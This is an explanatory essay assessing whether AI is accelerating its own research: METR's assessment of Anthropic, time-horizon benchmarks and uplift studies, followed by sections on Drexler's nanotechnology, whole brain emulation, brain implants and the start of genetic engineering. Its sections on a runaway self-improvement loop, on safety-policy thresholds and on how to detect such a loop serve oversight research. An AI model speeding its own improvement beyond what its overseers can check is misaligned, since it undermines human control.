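METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though more computing power is the usual explanation for faster progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR's own figure of about 80% is a subjective guess. If that figure is right, progress would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and AI multiplied this by about 1.7.

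The 80% applies to October 2026. The team thought that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. So some of the acceleration in the data came from human research.

The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That change can explain the speedup without a feedback loop. The speedup also means that METR's baseline period was already one of fast progress, at least for the industry as a whole.

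Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would help outsiders estimate r, the returns to research, and judge whether the speed-up can continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this finding, which is perhaps the most important in the assessment for anyone worried about a runaway.

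Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, but the conclusions are still hard to check. Bot Mutiny also notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, and that one member of the team had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Anthropic's threshold

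Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, with two conditions (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company must "observe or expect" overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

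In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading the assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

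The two positions are closer than they sound, because the policy's "or" lets a company meet the threshold by expecting to meet it, which tells the public very little about what its present models do. The positions also concern slightly different quantities. METR measured well-specified tasks against the average pace of a particular period, while the policy refers to overall capabilities and the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, as the team thought possible, progress could have doubled by METR's standard but not by the policy's.

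A similar ambiguity had arisen in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that a factor above two seemed plausible. The outside team calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures, but the uncertainties are too large to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

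### How long a task AI can finish

METR is better known for its *time horizon*, which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average time of those who succeed gives each task a length. For some tasks, the length is only an expert's estimate.
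2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task. The chance is high for short tasks and low for long ones.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the system usually takes much less time. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code. The system's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

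*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain might have been almost nothing or more than tenfold, and the doubling time of two months implied by the two estimates is very uncertain. The interval was this wide because the test suite had too few long tasks left that the model could fail. In May 2026, METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable, so the 12-hour estimate is about the last from the old suite that deserves much weight.

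*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in the earlier plot at four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. When they designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

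The companies' own estimates give shorter horizons than the benchmark does. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work and 177 times Google's. This puts the companies' estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap arises because the companies had measured different models. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

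Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks have no solution, even a perfect agent can't solve more than 80% of them, and its measured horizon will be far too short. METR's human times also come from newcomers, which lengthens the benchmark's horizons. These effects could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

OpenAI's own results suggest that how hard real work is for AI depends on the type of task rather than its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. An agent that completes nearly half of those tasks but is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes must also fail at many short ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at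 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

### More activity and more progress

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) had experienced open-source developers work on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster. With newer data in February 2026, METR (2026) thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but it could no longer measure the effect well because many developers did not want to work without AI and avoided tasks where they might have to.

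The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If that figure measured progress, the company's models would presumably be improving far more than twice as fast.

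Counting output avoids this problem but introduces others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise, which suggests the extra code wasn't junk. But developers told to double their output can do so partly by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, and even sound code may have little value.

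Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, measured how far AI's effect on coding carried through to software that people used. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

AI research might behave differently, since a researcher's experiment doesn't need customers. On LessWrong, Kwa used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding, and each result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of results, and with it the amount of useful code. According to Clark, Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code, so either the other work limits research less strictly than this assumes or much of the new code isn't useful. If researchers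 still divided their time equally and the two kinds of work substituted moderately well for each other, ten times the code would mean about three times the research. A commenter described a case closer to the second explanation, in which AI lets people at their company test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports that the company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with those increases. In September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

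METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a better experiment because it holds the task fixed. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that adjusts an existing model) run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, chosen so that success could be measured by how fast the script ran. But it is unusually relevant because it measures how much more one generation of AI helps people than an earlier one.

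| What was measured | Source | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal speed, by staff's own estimate | Polls at Anthropic, in Brinsa | About 12 times |
| Code written per researcher at Anthropic | Clark | Almost 10 times |
| Coding activity | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Up to 2.8 times |
| Pull requests per developer | He and colleagues | 2 times |
| Speed on one research task, newer model against older | METR | 1.8 times |
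| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | METR | About 1.9 times |
| Software releases | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | 1.3 times |

The rows cover different people and periods, so the table can't show exactly how much of the extra effort fails to turn into results. But the largest figures measure effort, while the smaller ones mostly measure results. The tenfold rise in code is probably several times larger than the actual speed-up of AI research.

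### How near current systems are to superintelligence

The best case that AI has already surpassed the best humans in some field comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large grid of numbers, although one can compute the determinant, which has a very similar formula.

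Experts had worked on these problems for decades. A proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every logical step of an argument, but someone or something has to find the argument first. These results are therefore strong evidence that AI can do more than speed up routine work.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on much more ordinary work. It gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

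This is very fast progress, and it weakens any claim that messy work is out of AI's reach. But the best agent still fell short of a paid professional on nearly three projects in five. Superintelligence requires greatly exceeding the *best* people in virtually all domains, which is a much higher standard than matching an ordinary freelancer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

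AI systems can solve a problem that the world's best mathematicians could not and still produce work that a small research group would reject. The likely reason is that they are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and success is easy to reward when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. On the available evidence, present systems are superhuman in parts of a few domains but are not superintelligent.

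Some AI research is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The later assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

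### What would confirm or refute a runaway

A doubling of the pace could mean that AI has given research a single boost, after which progress continues at the new speed. Or the boost may grow as the models improve, so that the pace rises to four and then eight times the old one, with less time between each step. A single estimate for October 2026 is not enough to tell which is happening. As Ord showed, no finite series of measurements can prove that growth will become infinite, so data could at most confirm that acceleration has continued for several generations.

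Repeated assessments would be the most direct test for a feedback loop. If the speedup factor rose from about 2 to 4 over the next year, while computing power and staff grew no faster than before, the rise would be hard to explain without such a loop. If the factor stayed near 2 while models became much better and took over more of the work, that would be good evidence of a bottleneck, but it would not rule out a later runaway, because the next generation of models might have the missing ability.

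Time horizons offer another test, because in a runaway their doubling time would keep shrinking. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. The doubling time has apparently shortened since then, but this could have been a single drop rather than a continuing decline. To find out which, the researchers would need tasks long enough that the newest models still fail at many of them. Such tasks are expensive to build, because someone has to measure how long people take to do them.

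Researchers could turn the pilot with Fable 5 into a third test by repeating it with each new model. If each generation adds less to research speed than the one before, the feedback loop is weakening. But the tasks would have to include choosing what to study, as well as making code faster, before researchers could learn much from the results about whether AI progress would run away.

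## Nanotechnology: design calculations and laboratory results

Nanotechnology does not itself produce a mind. People who expect it to lead to superintelligence propose using it in one of three ways: to build much denser computers to run AI, to scan a brain finely enough to copy it in software, or to send tiny robots into the brain to connect it to machines. All three proposals began as calculations about devices that nobody had built. Experiments have since tested parts of each, mostly with tools that have little to do with the original designs.

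### Drexler's assembler

The case for assemblers comes from Drexler, in *Engines Of Creation*, his book of 1986. It starts with the ribosome, a machine in living cells that reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a protein in the order they specify. Nature therefore already has programmable machines that build molecules, and Drexler expected engineers to extend the idea in stages:

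1. Biochemists learn to design proteins that fold into the shapes they want.
2. They make protein machines that hold a large molecule, bring a small one up against it at a chosen spot, and bond the two together.
3. The protein machines build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or diamond, which can work in acid or in a vacuum.
4. Some of these tougher machines are assemblers, able to bond atoms in almost any stable pattern, including the pattern of another assembler.

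Drexler answered most objections from physics by pointing to cells. Heat makes molecules shake, but the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations because it proofreads the copies. Radiation damages molecules, but cells repair or replace them. Drexler argued that evolution never produced assemblers, however useful they might be, because it works by small changes, and a cell cannot shut down while it replaces all its protein machinery with something else.

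This is a good argument that molecular machines can exist and be reliable. It is much weaker support for the last two stages, because cells build with soft materials in water and, as Drexler noted, no cell makes diamond fibre.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gave a design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes his minimal assembler as having about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, in a volume 100 nanometres on a side. It can tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each operation adds one atom, a machine that accurate would build a flawless copy of itself about four times in five. With one error in a million operations, it would make about 20 mistakes per copy and almost never produce a flawless one.

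Drexler also calculated that machines like this could carry out about a million operations a second, so an assembler would take about 20 seconds to copy itself. But a gram of carbon contains 5 × 10^22 atoms, and one assembler working at that speed would need more than a billion years to place them. Assemblers would have to make more assemblers before they could make anything large enough to see, and this self-copying also makes grey goo imaginable.

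### A computer made of sliding rods

Drexler's best-known design for a molecular computer uses sliding rods instead of electronics. The rods are about a nanometre wide and have knobs on them. Where two rods cross, the position of one determines whether its knob blocks the other or lets it slide. Each crossing therefore acts as a switch, and a computer needs little more than many switches that can operate one another.

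Drexler expected electronic nanocomputers to be faster than mechanical ones. But mechanical ones are easier to understand and model, so he used them to make a fairly cautious estimate of what atomically precise hardware could do. Signals in the rods would travel only at the speed of sound, but the short distances would make this less of a limitation.

According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), Drexler's benchmark computer has a million switches and 10,000 registers, fits in a cube 400 nanometres wide, and carries out about a billion operations a second on 60 billionths of a watt. Ten million of these computers would reach 10^16 operations a second, Kurzweil's figure for a human brain. Together they would be about as wide as a hair and use 0.6 watts.

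The energy figures look impossible at first. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is roughly 3 × 10^−21 joules. Freitas puts the heat from one of Drexler's switches at 1.3 × 10^−23 joules per cycle, less than 1/200 of E.

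The design does not break the law, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Clearing a register, which stores one bit, is an example of erasing. In Drexler's design, a tiny part rests on one side of a barrier for 0 and on the other side for 1. To clear the register, the machine lowers the barrier so that the part can move freely between the sides, then pushes it to the 0 side with a spring. Afterwards nothing in the register shows which side the part started on, and losing that information releases heat. A switch can avoid this by sliding its rods back the way they came, which recovers most of the energy and destroys no information. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* adds that all the energy losses Drexler identified in the switches approach zero as the rods move more slowly.

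If every switch and register operates once per cycle, the million switches would give off about 13 billionths of a watt and the 10,000 registers about 29 billionths. Erasing the registers would therefore produce most of the heat, even though the machine has a hundred times as many switches.

These are still calculations about a machine that nobody has made. *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules* (Merkle, 1989) gives an earlier estimate of the heat from one switching operation, about 10^−21 joules, which is nearly 80 times higher than the later one. The closest experiment Freitas mentions is a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres wide, which researchers built and operated with a probe microscope in 1996. Cooling would also be difficult, because a cubic centimetre packed with these computers would give off about a megawatt of heat. Drexler proposed pumping coolant through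 branching channels at nearly the speed of sound.

Chipmakers reached Kurzweil's figure without assemblers, using lithography, which projects patterns of light onto silicon and etches them in. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, performs about 1.5 × 10^16 operations a second at its lowest precision.

| | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler's rod computer (never built) | 10^9 | 60 billionths of a watt | 2 × 10^16 |
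| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1,400 watts | 10^13 |
| Human brain, by Kurzweil's estimate | 10^16 | 20 watts | 5 × 10^14 |

The comparison is rough because "operation" means something different in each row. The chip's operations are calculations on four-bit numbers, and nobody knows how many it would take to match what a brain does in a second. But if Kurzweil's figure was about right, lack of raw computing speed stopped being the obstacle to superintelligent AI some time ago.

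Nanotechnology could still speed up AI development by providing denser computers, provided that someone can build them. A thousandfold gain in operations per joule would let a company run about a thousand times as many artificial researchers, or experiments, on the same electricity, which would ease the compute bottleneck in the models of self-improving AI.

### The dispute with Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996. He made two objections in Scientific American in 2001. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction site to steer a reaction, but the manipulators needed to do this would not fit in so small a space because they are made of atoms too. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that atoms would bond to the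 manipulators and not come off.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that handle separate atoms. His machines would instead position reactive molecules, and the other atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

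Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that an assembler that worked like an enzyme would have the same limits. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. An assembler that worked without water would need a whole field of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

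Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. In what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping them apart until the right moment. Chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors from reactive gases without water or enzymes, so he saw no reason why controlling where the molecules meet should make this impossible.

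Smalley was not persuaded, writing that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but rarely the one you want. He compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes need to be in water, since chemists had used them in organic solvents in the 1980s. But Smalley's last objection was a good one. A general-purpose assembler needs a large set of reactions that work nearly every time, in sequence, on a structure that changes with each step, and Drexler had calculations rather than experiments to show that such a set exists. Drexler's letters did not help his case, because he first compared assemblers to enzymes and then said that they would contain none. This makes sense only to a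 reader who knows that he wanted to use protein machines to build the first tougher machines.

Congress had meanwhile asked for an assessment. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that self-assembling molecules can already form materials and devices of moderate complexity. It also explained that self-assembly alone will not produce very complex ones because it cannot correct its errors, so the chance of a fatal mistake rises with the number of parts until almost nothing works.

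The committee said that the calculations behind Drexler's proposals used accepted science but that many of the key ideas remained undemonstrated. Someone can show that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems. Its assessment was closer to a request for experiments than to a rejection, although people sometimes cite it as a rejection.

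### What laboratories have built

Researchers began placing single atoms before Smalley wrote. In 1989 an IBM team arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a probe with a tip as fine as one atom. The National Research Council noted that in many early experiments, weak bonds held the atoms in place and the structures survived only at very low temperatures. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois removed selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, leaving a sturdier pattern that could guide further chemistry at room temperature. An Australian project then used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in silicon.

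Drexler's proposal requires strong bonds and a tool that forms them by position alone, a process called *mechanosynthesis*. The most relevant recent work comes from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, which uses an "inverted" tunnelling microscope. An ordinary tunnelling microscope scans a flat surface with a tip whose exact shape is hard to know, which is a problem if the tip has to take part in a reaction. The inverted version puts molecules of a known shape on the flat surface and uses them as the tools.

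*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that the company used this method to add carbon atoms to a clean silicon crystal and remove silicon atoms from it at controlled positions. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) built carbon structures on hydrogen-coated silicon, controlling both where the atoms went and how they bonded (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They write that researchers had recently demonstrated individual steps of this kind, but not the controlled assembly of extended, strongly bonded structures. Building upwards from a surface requires placing reactive fragments reliably and then carrying out further reactions on what is already there.

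This is good evidence against the broad version of Smalley's objection. Mechanical positioning can make and break strong bonds on a surface without enzymes or liquid. But only a few such reactions have been demonstrated, and adding carbon to a surface is much simpler than making a bearing or a motor.

Other groups have moved more atoms or automated the work. Haykelson (2026), in *Scientists Come Closer to Arranging Atoms at Will* (in Hebrew), reports that a team at MIT arranged about 40,000 atoms inside a crystal according to a plan. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules. According to Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, the system spent more than 25 hours moving them one at a time to make a structure with electronic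 properties the researchers had chosen in advance.

Speed is a serious obstacle. At one atom a minute, placing the 20 million atoms in Drexler's minimal assembler would take 38 years of continuous work. *Xiangshan Science Conference* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese-language report on a November meeting about atomic manufacturing, quotes the researcher Chen Hui as saying that probe microscopes are precise but that efficiency and repeatability remain bottlenecks. Using many probes at once would increase speed but not reduce errors.

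DNA offers a different compromise, because trillions of strands can assemble themselves at once. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) includes programmed DNA structures among the foundations that are no longer hypothetical. The most assembler-like example is a miniature assembly line that Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built in 2010. A DNA walker moved past three DNA machines, each of which could be set to give it a gold particle or not, so the line could make eight different products.

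It was programmable, but the researchers had to supply the particles ready-made and add fresh DNA strands to drive each step. DNA machines are soft and work in water, so they resemble the protein machines in the early stages of Drexler's plan more than the tough ones he eventually wanted. Forty years after his book, nobody has built an assembler of either kind, and no published machine can copy itself from simple molecules under mechanical control.

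### Scanning a brain

Drexler's book also describes *disassemblers*, which would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record what they removed. In The Futurist, Kurzweil applied a similar idea to brains. He expected nanobots to scan them in enough detail for researchers to learn how a brain creates meaning and reproduce the process in a machine. Whole brain emulation goes further by copying a particular brain, whether or not anyone understands it. A working copy would start with human-level intelligence, and its owners could make it superhuman in speed or numbers by running it on more hardware.

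*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimated how much computing power this would take. The answer depends almost entirely on how much detail matters:

| What the software has to simulate | Operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| Networks of simplified neurons that send pulses | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity in the separate parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
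| The chemistry of metabolism as well | 10^25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The first of these is within reach, since the fastest supercomputers passed 10^18 operations a second in 2022. The second would take about 670,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips using four-bit arithmetic, which probably isn't accurate enough. The last is beyond any computer seriously proposed so far. Even Drexler's rod computers, at 2 × 10^16 operations per joule, would need more power than the sun puts out.

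Sandberg and Bostrom thought one of the first three levels would probably be enough. They estimated that the scan would then need to show details about 5 nanometres across, in slices about 50 nanometres thick. Electron microscopes can already do that without nanobots, so the difficulty is the scale of the task.

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton, published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Software traced the neurons through the images, and people spent about 33 working years correcting its mistakes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a diagram of a human brain would take about 20 million working years.

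In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections. The imaging took roughly six months and produced 1,600 terabytes of data. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it at the same resolution with the same microscopes would take about 600,000 years and produce about 2 billion terabytes.

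Those are reasons to expect a long wait, but they don't prove it can't happen. The work divides easily among many microscopes, and tracing software is improving quickly. There are also alternatives to electron microscopes. In 2025 a group in Austria, working with Google, published a method that swells brain tissue in a gel to about 16 times its original width, so that an ordinary light microscope can follow the connections. The method can also show where particular proteins are, which electron microscopes mostly cannot.

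### From a wiring diagram to a working copy

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect. A simulation also requires knowing how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how all of this changes as the animal learns. Researchers can guess some of this from the images, because larger connections tend to be stronger. Chemicals that spread through the tissue and alter many neurons at once leave much less of a trace.

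The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published nearly all of its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a simulation that reproduces the worm's full range of behavior. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated its neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside their direct connections.

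Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated its whole brain with very simple neurons, using the wiring diagram and a prediction of which connections excite and which inhibit. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly identified neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) did not know the electrical properties of the neurons in the fly's visual system, so they trained a simulation with the right wiring to detect motion and used the training to estimate them. The simulated neurons' activity then agreed with recordings from real flies in many earlier experiments.

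For some tasks, then, the wiring contains much of what one needs to know. But both teams tested fairly direct paths from the senses to a response, and a copy of a person would also have to reproduce memory, judgement and learning accurately. Small errors would add up over hours of thinking, and nobody knows how large they can be before the copy stops thinking sensibly.

Simulation has meanwhile advanced further than scanning. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced that they had simulated an entire mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from general data about mouse brains, so it models a typical cortex rather than that of a particular mouse.

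Nanobots, if anyone could make them, would probably be most useful for recording neurons in a living brain, because a dead, sliced brain no longer shows what its neurons do. *Scalable Neuroscience*, a university research note, describes the challenge of recording billions of neurons at millisecond resolution and then working out what they are doing. Even one bit per neuron per millisecond would come to about 11 terabytes a second for a human brain. In the mouse project, researchers recorded neurons while the animal watched videos and mapped the tissue afterwards, but they recorded only about 75,000, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain.

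Bostrom expected emulation to need better equipment but no new theory. The work on worms and flies suggests this is only partly right. Researchers will need a theory of which details they can leave out, because the roadmap's estimates differ by a factor of ten million even among the levels of detail it describes as plausible.

### Joining brains to machines

Kurzweil expected that by about 2030, billions of nanobots would be augmenting people's brains. They would enter through the bloodstream, add new connections between neurons, suppress old ones, and let people download knowledge and skills.

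By Drexler's figures, a billion nanobots in the brain, each carrying his benchmark computer, would give off 60 watts, about three times as much as the brain itself. That much extra heat would probably be fatal, so the nanobots would need much slower computers. Freitas describes one with 2,000 switches that would run a million times more slowly. Nanobots with such computers could pass on signals, but most of the additional thinking would have to happen in machines outside the head.

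Present implants instead use electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain, and software that learns to translate the activity the electrodes pick up. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. A billion nanobots would provide one for every 86 neurons. The company gave its first patient an implant in January 2024 and reported 21 trial participants in January 2026. The first patient controlled a computer cursor at 8 bits per second in a standard test, while Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

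Speech implants are perhaps more impressive. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease. His implant had 256 electrodes, and the system identified 97.5% of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. People usually speak at around 150 words a minute in conversation.

These devices have changed patients' lives, and they are improving. But they restore abilities that most people already have, and they work more slowly than a healthy hand or voice. They also transmit far less than the 100 bits per second that Vinge thought would greatly help stroke patients. They contain nothing like a nanobot, and no laboratory has put a robot small enough to fit in a capillary into a human brain and had it exchange signals with neurons.

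Better hardware might not raise intelligence in any case. Bostrom raises two doubts in *SRG 4*: implants would struggle to beat eyes and hands, and the brain has other bottlenecks. Reading illustrates both. The human eye sends roughly 10 million bits per second to the brain, yet people read only a few hundred words a minute. The delay must come from understanding the words, so a faster connection would do little for a healthy reader.

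Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one brain to another. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain stores concepts in its own way. This fits experience with implants, where engineers usually have to retrain the software for each patient, even to decode a simple intended hand movement. A skill or a theory would presumably be much harder to translate.

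An implant might still improve thinking directly, rather than by speeding up input and output. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. They recorded the patterns that came before successful recall and played each patient's own patterns back during a memory test, which improved performance by about 35%. Bostrom's point about eyes and hands doesn't apply here, because the stimulation improved memory itself. But the trial was small, the patients had a condition that often harms memory, and the test measured memory for pictures over an hour rather than reasoning.

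The remaining possibility is an implant connecting a person to an AI system that does the thinking. If the AI is already superintelligent, the implant is not the source of the superintelligence. If the AI is not superintelligent, the person and the AI might achieve more together than either could alone, but most of that benefit is already available through a screen and keyboard.

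## Genetic engineering: population studies, selection models and embryo experiments

Engineers would have to invent assemblers and nanobots before either could raise anyone's intelligence. Genetic engineering can start with a fertilised human egg, which already grows into a thinking brain without anyone needing to understand how. Making that brain more intelligent requires knowing which differences in DNA go with higher intelligence and having a safe way to choose or change them. Researchers know a fair amount about these differences but much less about how to change them safely.

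### What population studies show

*Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins' IQ scores correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins' at 0.50, the extra half that identical twins share accounts for the gap of 0.30. All the genes together account for twice that, so heritability is 60%. In 2010, Haworth and colleagues pooled data on 11,000 pairs of twins and found that heritability rose from 41% at age 9 to 66% at age 17.

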